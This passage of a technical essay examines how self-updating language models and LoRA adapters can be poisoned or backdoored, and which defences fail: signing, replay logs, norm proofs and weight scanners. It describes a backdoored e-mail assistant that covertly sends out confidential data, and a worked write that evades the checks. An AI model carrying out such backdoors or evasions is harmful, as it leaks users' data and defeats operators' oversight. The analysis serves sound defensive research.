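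The benefit is smaller on more realistic material. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried the method on questions about long chat histories, and accuracy rose only from 33.4% to 33.6%. They suspected that irrelevant text was outweighing the useful parts. Strengthening the writes from chunks that contained the answer raised accuracy to 37.8%, while strengthening those from irrelevant chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. Text can therefore damage the weights even without an attacker. Their remedy scales each write by the chunk's relevance to the user's question, so the question also influences the weights.

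### Adapters and training data made on demand

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to read a document and produce a LoRA adapter in less than a second. With the adapter, a language model can answer questions about the document without having it in its input. On SQuAD, a reading test, the model reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the text in its input. An earlier system, Text-to-LoRA, also generated adapters from text.

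Until recently, this worked only for models with up to 14 billion weights. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) generates adapters for a model with 284 billion. The model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in an unfamiliar document with the adapter and 63.4% without it. This measures how well the adapter stores the text, and the company behind the system has not yet shown that it helps with practical tasks. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to update an agent repeatedly as a supervisor gives it feedback in words.

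A model can also write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage and writes "self-edits" that specify the data, and sometimes the settings, for its next round of training. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that improve the model's later performance. The model's accuracy on SQuAD questions, answered without seeing the passage, rose from 33.5% to 47.0%.

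A hypernetwork that generates an adapter from a document resembles a just-in-time compiler, with the document as source code and the adapter as compiled output. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that safety instructions are well suited to being converted into weights. A hypernetwork that can convert an operator's instructions may also convert instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document.

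### Why the usual checks no longer apply

Three of the five assumptions behind the protections for conventional code fail when a system changes its own weights. The first is that a known good value is available for comparison. After a model has read half a document, the only way to find out what its weights should be is to repeat the calculation.

Writing the weights and running the network also become one process. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a family of models that update a compact state as they process earlier tokens and use it to process later ones. A server could still make the matrix writable only between chunks, much as macOS does with generated code. But the write-or-execute rule is useful because it blocks unexpected writes, and these writes are expected. There is also not always a single current matrix. Feng and colleagues save time by computing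 the versions for many chunks of a long text in parallel.

Finally, nobody approves the individual changes. At 1,024 tokens per chunk, a document of 65,536 tokens causes 64 writes to each writable matrix, and the document's author largely determines the content of those writes. The operator has authorised the update rule but may not know who the author is.

Whether to call a fast weight matrix weights or data is partly a matter of description, since Irie and Gershman treat it as the hidden state of a recurrent network. If it is just memory, it may not need signing. Nobody signs a KV cache, although it also depends on the input and affects every later word. This argument is convincing for a matrix that starts at zero and holds one user's text. It is weaker for In-Place Test-Time Training, which writes to a matrix that already contains part of what the model learnt in training, and weaker still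 if the changes persist or affect other users.

### Poisoning through updates

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack on image classifiers that adapt to the pictures they receive. The classifier processes pictures from several users in one batch, adjusts itself to the batch and then labels every picture in it. The attacker has a copy of the original weights and can submit slightly altered pictures, but cannot see or change anyone else's. The attacker wants the classifier to give a chosen wrong label to any picture that contains a certain pattern.

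On small, artificially distorted pictures, the attack gave the chosen label to 79% to 96% of the pictures with the pattern, depending on the pattern and the adaptation method. Without the attack, about 3% received that label. The overall mix of labels stayed close to normal, so an operator monitoring it would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Averaging the weights over time cut the success rate to about 13%, but the attacker could raise it to about 41% by varying the submitted pictures.

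The results for language models are more mixed. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method in which a model answers each question 64 times, treats the most common answer as correct and adjusts its weights towards it. When they added harmful requests to a stream of mathematics questions, most models refused more often, partly because refusals tend to have the same wording and so become the most common answer. On one set of requests, however, one model's rate of harmful answers rose from 82% to 94%.

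Performance on mathematics suffered in every case. A Llama model with 3 billion weights started at 22.0% and rose to 31.5% on a clean stream, but fell to 18.1% on one of the mixed streams. Harmless instructions also made three models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so a filter that removes only harmful inputs would miss part of the problem.

Even temporary weight changes can weaken a model's refusals. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, let models adapt to a single harmful request before answering it, then discarded the changes. The share of requests that received at least one harmful answer in ten attempts rose from 4% to 17% on average. The two largest models barely changed, and two models on a commercial training service gave no harmful answers under this procedure. The effect was much stronger when the user could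 also supply training examples.

Some models compress their input into a running state, which related attacks can corrupt without changing any weights. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that certain short phrases irreversibly overwrite information in that state. Ordinary transformers, which keep a separate record for each token, did not have this weakness.

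### A small write with a large effect

A numerical example provides a test for possible defences. Suppose a writable matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, with typical entries of about 0.02 in size. An attacker's text causes a single write with η = 0.5, in which every entry of k and v is either 1/64 or −1/64. Each weight then changes by

0.5 × 1/64 × 1/64 ≈ 0.00012

which is 0.6% of its typical size.

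Suppose every entry of an input is 1 or −1. If the signs match those of k, every output changes by 0.5, compared with a typical output of about 1.3. If the signs are unrelated to k, the outputs typically change by only about 0.008. The write therefore has 64 times as much effect on the attacker's chosen input as on an ordinary one. If later layers respond to a shift in the direction v as they would to a harmless request, the model may stop refusing one kind of request and otherwise behave normally.

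### Signing the starting point and the rule

An operator can sign everything that is fixed before the first update, including the starting weights, the update formula, the learning rate, the chunk size and the code that computes the keys and values. A checker can then detect a tampered learning rate or a program that has replaced the update code. As with blended weights, this helps ensure that the weights are correctly derived from approved parts.

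The harmful write passes because it follows the approved rule exactly. For a self-referential matrix, the signature covers only the formula and the starting values. For SEAL, it covers the procedure but not the training data, which the model hasn't written yet at the time of signing.

### Keeping a log and replaying it

A log can record what caused each update. The server can make the log tamper-evident by chaining the entries' hashes, as measured boot does. It also has to send the latest hash regularly to another machine. Otherwise an attacker could rewrite the whole log undetected.

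The choice of what to record makes an enormous difference to storage. Take a model with 8 billion weights and eight writable matrices of 4,096 × 14,336, the size that Llama 3.1 8B uses. Together, the matrices have about 470 million weights and take up 0.94 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. With one update for every 1,024 tokens, a million updates cover about a billion tokens:

| What the log keeps | Per update | For a million updates |
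|---|---|---|
| A copy of the writable matrices | 0.94 GB | 940 TB |
| The keys and values | 302 MB | 302 TB |
| The tokens, at 4 bytes each | 4 KB | 4 GB |
| A hash of the matrices | 32 bytes | 32 MB |

The tokens and hashes are enough if the checker can recompute everything else. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so replaying a billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 11 hours. The updates add about 6%, and long texts add more because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

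A checker rarely needs to replay everything. If the server also saves the matrices after every 10,000 updates, the copies take up 94 gigabytes, and the checker can replay the updates between two consecutive copies in about seven minutes. If the weights return to their starting values after each document, replaying a document of 65,536 tokens takes about three seconds.

Exact replay requires deterministic arithmetic. The parallel method that Feng and colleagues use sums all the earlier updates, then adds the total to the starting weights. They point out that this is mathematically equivalent to making the updates one by one, but as with blended weights, the order of addition can change the rounded result. Any difference then affects the model's calculations for the next chunk, and so the next update.

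The checker must therefore add and round exactly as the server did. Allowing small differences would be risky, since the harmful write changes each weight by only 0.00012. Methods that use randomness also need a fuller log. In the experiments by Khattar and colleagues, a 250-step run generated 128,000 answers, and a checker would need either those answers or the random numbers used to generate them.

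Generated adapters are easier to replay because each one depends on a single text. *vSFT* points out that an operator can store and edit them as text and rebuild them when needed. If the operator also records the hypernetwork's hash and uses deterministic arithmetic, the rebuilt adapter should match the original bit for bit.

Replaying the log reproduces the harmful write exactly, so this check does not detect it either. Once somebody notices the harm, the operator can search the log for the input that caused it, return to an earlier copy of the weights and replay the inputs since then, leaving that one out. But the log also contains everything that users submitted. If the operator deletes a user's text at their request, nobody can replay that part of the log any more, and the checker has to start again from the next saved copy of the weights.

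### Discarding changes after each session

Restoring the starting weights after each session returns the system to known good values. The server should copy them from a clean original, because subtracting the updates could leave rounding errors. Each session also needs its own copy of the writable matrices. At 0.94 gigabytes per copy, 50 simultaneous sessions take up 47 gigabytes of GPU memory.

The harmful write then disappears when the session ends, but it works until then, and an agent's session may last for days. Even a short session may be long enough, as Antonelli and colleagues showed for a single request. If the write came from a web page that the user asked the model to read, the user is also the victim.

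Restoring the weights after every batch would come too late to stop the attack by Nguyen and Nguyen, because the attacker's pictures are in the same batch as the victim's. To prevent this, the server would have to adapt to each user's pictures separately. Discarding changes also defeats the purpose of systems that are meant to learn from one session to the next.

### Confining writes to a few weights

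In-Place Test-Time Training already limits where updates can go. In the example with eight writable matrices, they make up about 6% of the model. The server can put the rest in read-only memory and check it against a signed hash. This resembles the First Draft's 13-digit rule, but that rule also prevented changes to an instruction's operation, so a fetch instruction remained a fetch instruction. Nothing comparable limits what a model can do once part of a matrix has changed.

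A very small writable part can be enough. The classifiers that Nguyen and Nguyen attacked could adjust only the numbers that scale and shift the signals between layers, which make up well under 1% of such a network. (The attack also worked partly through averages over the batch, which are not stored weights at all.)

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give a benign example of how much a few well-chosen numbers can change a model. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting 13 numbers (26 bytes). A fixed rule expands these numbers into changes to many weights. The result depended on reinforcement learning, and training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large.

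Confining writes to part of the network does not stop the harmful write, which needs only one writable matrix. The main benefit of confinement is that ordinary methods can still check everything outside the writable part.

### Proving that the total change is small

An operator could allow any update that keeps the weights close to the signed original. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) develops zero-knowledge proofs that a retrained model's weights W* are within a set distance of the original W₀. The same proofs could in principle cover a model that changes its own weights.

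They define three limits on the change Δ = W* − W₀. The delta-rule update from earlier, with the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), serves as an example:

| Limit | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | √(3² + 4²) = 5 |
| Rank | The smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to Δ | 1 |
| Sparsity | The number of weights that changed | 2 |

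For the norm, the prover multiplies each entry of Δ by a random 1 or −1 and adds up the results. In the example, the sum is 7, 1, −1 or −7, and the root mean square of these values is 5, which equals the norm. The verifier accepts if 40 such sums are all below a threshold.

To show that Δ has rank at most r, the prover writes it as a polynomial in which the power of X gives the row and the power of Y gives the column. The example becomes 3 + 4Y. A matrix of rank 1 always gives a polynomial in X times a polynomial in Y. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2 and gives 1 + XY, which can't be factored this way. The prover commits to the factors of up to r such products, and the verifier checks at a random point that the products add up to the polynomial for Δ. For a matrix of the size tested, a false claim passes with probability below 1 in 2²⁴³.

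To prove sparsity, the prover commits to a list of at most k changes. The verifier then uses random weighted sums to check that these changes account for the whole difference between W₀ and W*.

Shang and colleagues measured the following for a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096:

| Limit | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, with 40 random sums | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19 s |
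| Rank of at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 29 s |
| At most 100 changed weights | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49 s |

The proofs for all of GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights, took up 1.7 megabytes. They took about six minutes to produce and about 10 milliseconds to verify. The prototype only simulated some of the cryptography, so these figures would be different in a finished system.

The norm test seems to be weaker than reported. Shang and colleagues write that it rejected 498 of 500 models whose change was 1.5 times the limit. But with the settings they give, the threshold is 4.4 times the limit. Each random sum for such a model would exceed that threshold about 0.3% of the time, so at least one of the 40 sums would exceed it for only about 13% of these models. The change would have to be nearly three times the limit for the test to reject 99.5% of models.

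The limits also suit some kinds of update better than others. A generated adapter has a low rank by design, but if the server merges it into the base weights, rounding usually means the resulting change is no longer low-rank. In-Place Test-Time Training adds a rank-one product for each token, so a single chunk can produce a change of rank 1,024, and four chunks can reach the maximum rank for a matrix with 4,096 rows. These products normally change every weight in the matrix, so a sparsity limit isn't useful either, and only the limit on the norm remains.

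Norm proofs are also slow. At the measured speed, a proof for the eight writable matrices would take about nine minutes, so a server could produce one occasionally but not after every chunk. An operator with access to both sets of weights can calculate the norm directly, so the proof is useful mainly to an outsider who is not allowed to see them.

The harmful write passes the limits on rank and norm. Its rank is 1, and its norm is 0.5, compared with about 82 for the original matrix. For GPT-2, Shang and colleagues set a norm limit of 3.0 on much smaller matrices, and legitimate changes reached 2.9. The third limit, on sparsity, would reject the write because it changes all 16.8 million weights, but it would reject ordinary fast-weight updates for the same reason. A single flipped exponent bit satisfies any sparsity limit and can still ruin a model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter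 Backdoors* (2026) shows that ordinary low-rank adapters can contain hidden harmful behaviour, so low rank is not evidence of safety.

Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs limit how the weights change, not how the model behaves. If a network can amplify a change in its weights by at most a factor L, a norm limit of ε keeps the change in its output to at most L × ε. For a deep network, L is often so large that this bound is too loose to be much use. The certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do restrict behaviour, but they guarantee only that the model meets the stated requirement.

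### Measuring what an update does

A checker can also test the model before and after an update. Antonelli and colleagues propose this for companies that let customers trigger training. The company keeps a secret set of 100 harmful questions, each paired with the beginning of a harmful answer, and measures how likely the model is to produce those answers. It rejects any update that makes them much more likely.

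In experiments with four models, this test caught every update based on harmful examples and raised false alarms for at most 2% of harmless ones. The model must answer the test questions for every update, which is feasible for an occasional training request but takes a lot of computation if done after every 1,024 tokens. Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows or guesses the questions could evade the test, but they did not try it against such an attacker.

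The harmful write could go undetected even if the attacker doesn't know the test questions. Unless one of those questions resembles the attacker's chosen input, the write changes the matrix's output for them only about 1/64 as much as for that input, which may well be too little to trigger an alarm.

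## What intact, signed weights can still hide

Tests before signing can miss a harmful change just as tests of an update can, and the signature then protects whatever they missed.

People who rely on a signed model often combine three claims. The first is that the server has the approved bits, which a hash comparison can show. The second is that the approver is who they say they are, which a valid signature supports. The third is that the weights behave well, for which a signature is no evidence. Kaplan (2026) writes in *The Mole in the Model* that provenance can only show "who shipped it, not what it does".

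### A small adapter with a hidden instruction

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Kaplan built one into an adapter for an office assistant that can send e-mail, and Red Hat reproduced the attack in September 2026. The base model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion weights. The adapter had 8.8 million weights and took up 35 megabytes.

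Red Hat trained it on 270 invented examples. In 130 of them, the user mentions confidential drug research, and the assistant e-mails the data to an outside address before giving a normal reply. The other 140 teach ordinary behaviour, including 45 legitimate e-mails to colleagues, since an assistant that never sent any would arouse suspicion. Training took six and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card. Red Hat then tried four prompts, with an e-mail tool that only wrote to a file:

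| Prompt | Base model | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail a colleague | Normal | Normal |
| Answer a public question | Normal | Normal |
| Help write a section using confidential data | Normal | Sends the data out |
| Summarise confidential data | Normal | Sends the data out |

The trigger therefore worked in both cases. This shows that the attack is possible but is little evidence of its reliability, since a backdoor that worked only a quarter of the time would still succeed in both cases one time in 16. Other demonstrations suggest that larger models are vulnerable too. Kaplan cites research in which backdoored adapters responded to their triggers nearly every time, and Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used LoRA to put backdoors into five open-weight models.

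A signed copy of Red Hat's adapter would pass every check at loading. A list of banned hashes would not help for long. According to *LoRATK*, an attacker can train a backdoor adapter once and merge it into many useful adapters without further training, and each merged file has a new hash.

### The reported attack on Cisco's model

The evidence for a second attack is much weaker. Das (2026) announced it in the abstract of a talk for the November conference of OWASP, a software-security organisation. Das reports inserting 136 kilobytes of new weights between two layers of Cisco's *Foundation Sec 8B Instruct*, a language model for cybersecurity work. Das says the altered model responds only to a hidden trigger phrase and passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison.

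Das says that Cisco's security team received a report of the attack, but no technical write-up or reply from Cisco appears to be public. The lack of a Cisco advisory proves little, because Cisco generally no longer issues individual advisories for low-risk findings. The abstract gives no trigger rate. It also describes a copy of the model that Das altered, so it is not evidence that the model Cisco distributes has a backdoor.

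Whether a hash comparison detects such a change depends on what the hash covers. The insertion leaves the original layers untouched, so a check of those layers alone would pass. A manifest of the whole folder should reveal an added or changed file, unless the publisher signed the folder after the insertion. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes a similar gap. The attacker leaves the weights alone but changes the computation graph, which specifies the model's operations and their order. The paper recommends hashing or signing the whole graph.

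A complete manifest does make it possible to detect changes made after signing. *BadEngram* (2026) tested one on a Qwen model that looks up part of its knowledge in a built-in memory. The verifier accepted the clean model and rejected it after an attack changed the weights that control how the model uses this memory. Red Hat's adapter is a harder case because the backdoor is already in the adapter when the publisher signs it.

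### Reading the weights for signs of a backdoor

Some researchers look for backdoors in the weights without running the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses singular values to do this. One can write any matrix as a sum of column-times-row products like those in *Neurocoder*, each multiplied by a number σ. The columns in these products are at right angles to one another, as are the rows, and every column and row has length 1. The σ values are the matrix's singular values. A rank-16 adapter matrix has at most 16 singular values above zero.

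A simple backdoor connects one trigger to one response, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected it to concentrate the change in a few of these products. They measure this partly through each singular value's share of the total, pᵢ, and the entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is low when a few shares dominate. Two invented adapters show the difference:

| | Concentrated | Spread out |
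|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 8, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Largest singular value | 8 | 4 |
| Norm | 8.12 | 5.83 |
| Share of the largest | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Entropy of the shares | 0.64 | 1.09 |

A fifth measure, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of the matrix are far larger than the rest. The detector computes all five measures for each of four matrices in one late layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. It multiplies each number by a learned factor, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score.

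Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per family. They tested each detector on another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters, and none made any errors. But 50 clean adapters without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, which would mean almost 600 false alarms on a hub with 10,000 clean adapters. The test adapters also had the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, a rare string and a short phrase, whereas Red Hat's trigger was a topic.

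An attacker who knew the test could try to spread the change over more singular values or put it in layers that the detector does not read. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect spreading to make the backdoor less effective but did not test this.

A related experiment suggests that an attacker may be able to evade detection without weakening the backdoor or reducing the model's accuracy. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared retrained models with their base model and ranked every token by how strongly the change in the weights acted on it. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar then trained eight more models with a penalty that kept this measurement low. The test failed on all eight, while the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Detection may also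 be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a study in which a method for detecting backdoored adapters from their weights was perfect for models with 1.5 billion weights but not far above guessing at 7 billion.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how retraining had changed a small model's weights, along with a short brief on what the retraining was supposed to do. The backdoor made generated code send web requests to the wrong address. For comparison, the same reviewer also read a summary of how the model's outputs had changed on six example tasks:

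| | Summary of the weights | Summary of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models found, all layers retrained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored adapters found | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean models flagged, all layers retrained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean adapters flagged | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The adapters changed only the attention part of the model. One of the two tables in the weight summary describes a different part, so it was empty. The failure therefore applies to this summary, not to every way of reading an adapter.

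When the brief said that the customer wanted the new web address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models. The same weights can be an attack for one customer and a requested feature for another, so the third claim makes sense only with a statement of what the model is supposed to do.

These results show that Red Hat goes too far in writing that static analysis of an adapter file reveals nothing about the behaviour its weights encode. They support using such tests to reject models, but not to clear them. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a scanner that identified 4 of 5 backdoored models but rated all 17 clean ones "suspicious", so it cleared none.

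### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some models, better scanners provably will not solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company can keep a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

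They prove two main results, which differ in what the inspector can see:

| | Backdoor based on signatures | Backdoor based on random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types of network |
| What the inspector can do | Run the model, but not look inside | Examine the weights, the training data and the random numbers used |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge the signatures | Certain mathematical problems, some of them about lattices, are hard |
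| What the inspector cannot do | Find a single input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |

The first construction adds a part to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the output if it does. Without the private key, nobody can produce such an input, even after seeing other inputs that worked. Publishers also use digital signatures to protect weight files. But someone who looks inside the model might notice the extra part.

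The second construction withstands that inspection too. Training these two types of network starts from random numbers. The attacker follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data but chooses starting numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern without the key would require solving one of the hard problems.

The theorem rules out an efficient scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in these networks. It does not show that ordinary backdoors are hard to find, and it does not cover language models trained in the usual way. According to Khilar, later papers extend the undetectability result to pretrained image networks, and to a class of deep networks where even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

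By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn if they can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. These labels mark the inputs that should set off the backdoor. The training procedure has to learn the rule from them, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. But the defender first needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, so the result helps with reconstructing a trigger after an incident, not with finding out whether a model has one.

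### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose it counts from 0 to 99 and then starts again, and somebody wants 30 + 45. Asking directly is risky, because this may be one of the bad inputs. The defender instead picks a random number, say 17, and asks for three other results:

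1. 30 + 17 = 47
2. 45 − 17 = 28
3. 47 + 28 = 75

All three answers are correct in at least 55% of attempts. The defender repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct after enough repetitions. The program does not change, so its hash and signature remain valid.

This works because addition has a known structure that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. The 2024 paper proves similar results where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. It makes no assumptions about the model, so the results hold even if an attacker designed it. But nobody knows a comparable structure for the correct answers to open-ended requests, so the method does not yet apply to a language model.

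Other ways of removing backdoors are less certain. The 2022 paper shows that its signature-based backdoors can survive further training, and Kaplan cites an Anthropic experiment in which a language model's backdoor survived several kinds of safety training. The 2022 paper also analyses adding random noise to the input, which helps only if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be.

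### What a publisher can add to a signature

An obvious safeguard is to test the weights before signing them. Red Hat recommends including prompts with confidential-looking content and prompts that should not trigger tool use. Such tests would probably have caught Red Hat's own adapter. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models, and such a scanner could be part of the same procedure.

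If a model passes N randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/N. With 3,000 tests, that limit is 0.1%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests. The estimate holds only for inputs like those in the tests, so it doesn't cover an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger and can use it every time, however rare the trigger is in normal use.

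The tester can then sign the results together with the hash of what they tested. *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (2020) proposed this for the built-in software of network devices. An inspector hashes the software they inspect and records the hash in a certificate. When a device later tries to join the network, attestation supplies its current hash for comparison. A certificate for an adapter would also have to specify the base model and settings, as the approved list does. It could include a hash of the test questions, so that the tester can keep them secret and later prove which ones they used. The customer still has to trust the tester, but no longer has to rely on the publisher's opinion of its own model.

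Records of the training data and process can show where the behaviour came from. One common form is an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components and documentation. The generator used in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) collects this information from the model's public page, including its description, licence and configuration. The list therefore mostly repeats what the publisher has stated, and signing it does not make it true. The makers of an adapter like Red Hat's could publish the 140 harmless examples and leave out the other 130.

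Reproducible training can expose that lie. A checker trains the adapter again from the published data and settings, then compares the hashes. At six and a half minutes per run, this is practical for a small adapter if the arithmetic is deterministic. The source of the random numbers matters too, because the second undetectable backdoor changes only those numbers. The 2022 paper suggests that the customer could supply them, or that several servers could generate them jointly. *PoTS* (2025) checks each training step as it happens, so it can reveal an attack before training ends.

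Retraining shows that the published data produced the weights. If that data contains poisoned examples, the checker will reproduce the backdoor exactly. Kaplan cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with up to 13 billion weights. A reviewer could easily spot 130 strange examples among 270, but not 250 among millions of documents.

### The price of frequent swapping

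A server with one fixed model needs these checks once per release. A server with n adapters needs n separate tests. Since some adapters are harmful only together, a server that combines them also needs tests of pairs, and there are

n(n − 1)/2

of those. Bulut's reviewer took a median of 11.7 seconds per model. At that speed, with one review at a time, the work would take:

| Adapters | Pairs | Time for single adapters | Time for all pairs |
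|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 4 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | 20 minutes | 16 hours |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 3.3 hours | 68 days |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 33 hours | 18.5 years |

These times are optimistic because they cover only reading a prepared summary. A test with 1,000 prompts at eight prompts per second takes about two minutes, which raises the total for all pairs of 1,000 adapters from 68 days to about two years. Testers can work in parallel to shorten the wait, but this doesn't reduce the total amount of testing.

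Updates add to the work. If one of 1,000 adapters changes, somebody has to test the new version alone and with each of the other 999. On a platform that produces a new version every five minutes, this testing would keep 39 of Bulut's reviewers constantly busy. A new base model invalidates every earlier result.

The number of signed test results grows in the same way, because each certificate applies to one combination of hashes and settings. The work of keeping training records and retraining grows more slowly, because nobody trains the pairs. Retraining 1,000 adapters like Red Hat's would take about four and a half days on one graphics card. But in a system that changes its own weights, every update is a training step, and reproducing it means replaying the logged inputs.

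Limits on what the model can do take about as much work for 10,000 adapters as for 10. A rule that the assistant may send e-mail only to company addresses would have stopped the theft in Red Hat's demonstration, whichever adapter was loaded. Kaplan, whose company sells software that monitors such actions, argues that they are the only reliable place to catch a backdoor. Limiting actions works less well when the harm is in the text itself, as when a coding model inserts a security hole into a program. *LoRAScan*, a detector from August 2026, covers some of these cases by rejecting suspicious prompts while leaving the adapter in use, but it has to examine every request.
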